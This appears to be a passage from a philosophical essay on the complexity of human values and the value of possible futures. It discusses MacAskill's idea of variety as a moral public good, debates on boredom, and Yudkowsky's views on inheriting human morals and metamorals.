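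A future can miss most of the possible value and still contain something of value. *No easy eutopia* measures futures against the best feasible one, and *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* calls it a mistake to conclude that a future worth a tiny fraction of that would be barren. Even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth only a tiny fraction of what a great future could achieve, and most people would be delighted to live there. Grace similarly suggests that an AI with imperfect values might bring about a wondrous utopia that isn't the best one. Yudkowsky makes the much stronger claim that the wrong values lead to a future whose loss nobody would mourn.

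A future can also lose a good that everyone in it values. MacAskill imagines many beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all arrive at the same best life. Each life may be full of variety, so nobody is bored, but the lives are all alike. If these beings also care about variety in the world, they may all prefer that different groups live differently. Yet each of them gains by keeping the best life and leaving variety to others, much as people benefit from clean air whether or not they help to pay for it. MacAskill therefore calls variety a moral public good. Making every being capable of boredom wouldn't solve this problem, because they also need a way to cooperate.

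### Whether complexity picks out a function

The complexity of value matters when choosing between functions that agree about ordinary lives. Simplicity favoured V = x over its rivals, but if human values contain a great deal of detail, a formula's shortness is weaker evidence that it is correct, and a theory that lists only one good has more to explain.

But complexity doesn't favour any particular long function. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible descriptions of 1,000 bytes, and nearly all would be terrible value functions. Long functions also have more details that we can't determine from ordinary lives, like the 200 in V = x(1 − x/200). So the argument gives a reason to distrust short functions at the extremes, but it doesn't identify a function we should trust there.

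Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit both human morals and what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to revise their morals. People could then improve their values without committing now to a written value function. But those standards also developed in ordinary lives, and may lead different people to different conclusions.

Suppose people could remove boredom from their minds and then enjoy their best hour over and over without tiring of it. A hedonist would see this as removing an unpleasant feeling that evolution gave us to keep us exploring and that we no longer need, while Yudkowsky would see it as losing something worth wanting for its own sake, even though it came from evolution. Both can accept the whole evolutionary account of boredom, and both can say that they are revising their values by human standards.
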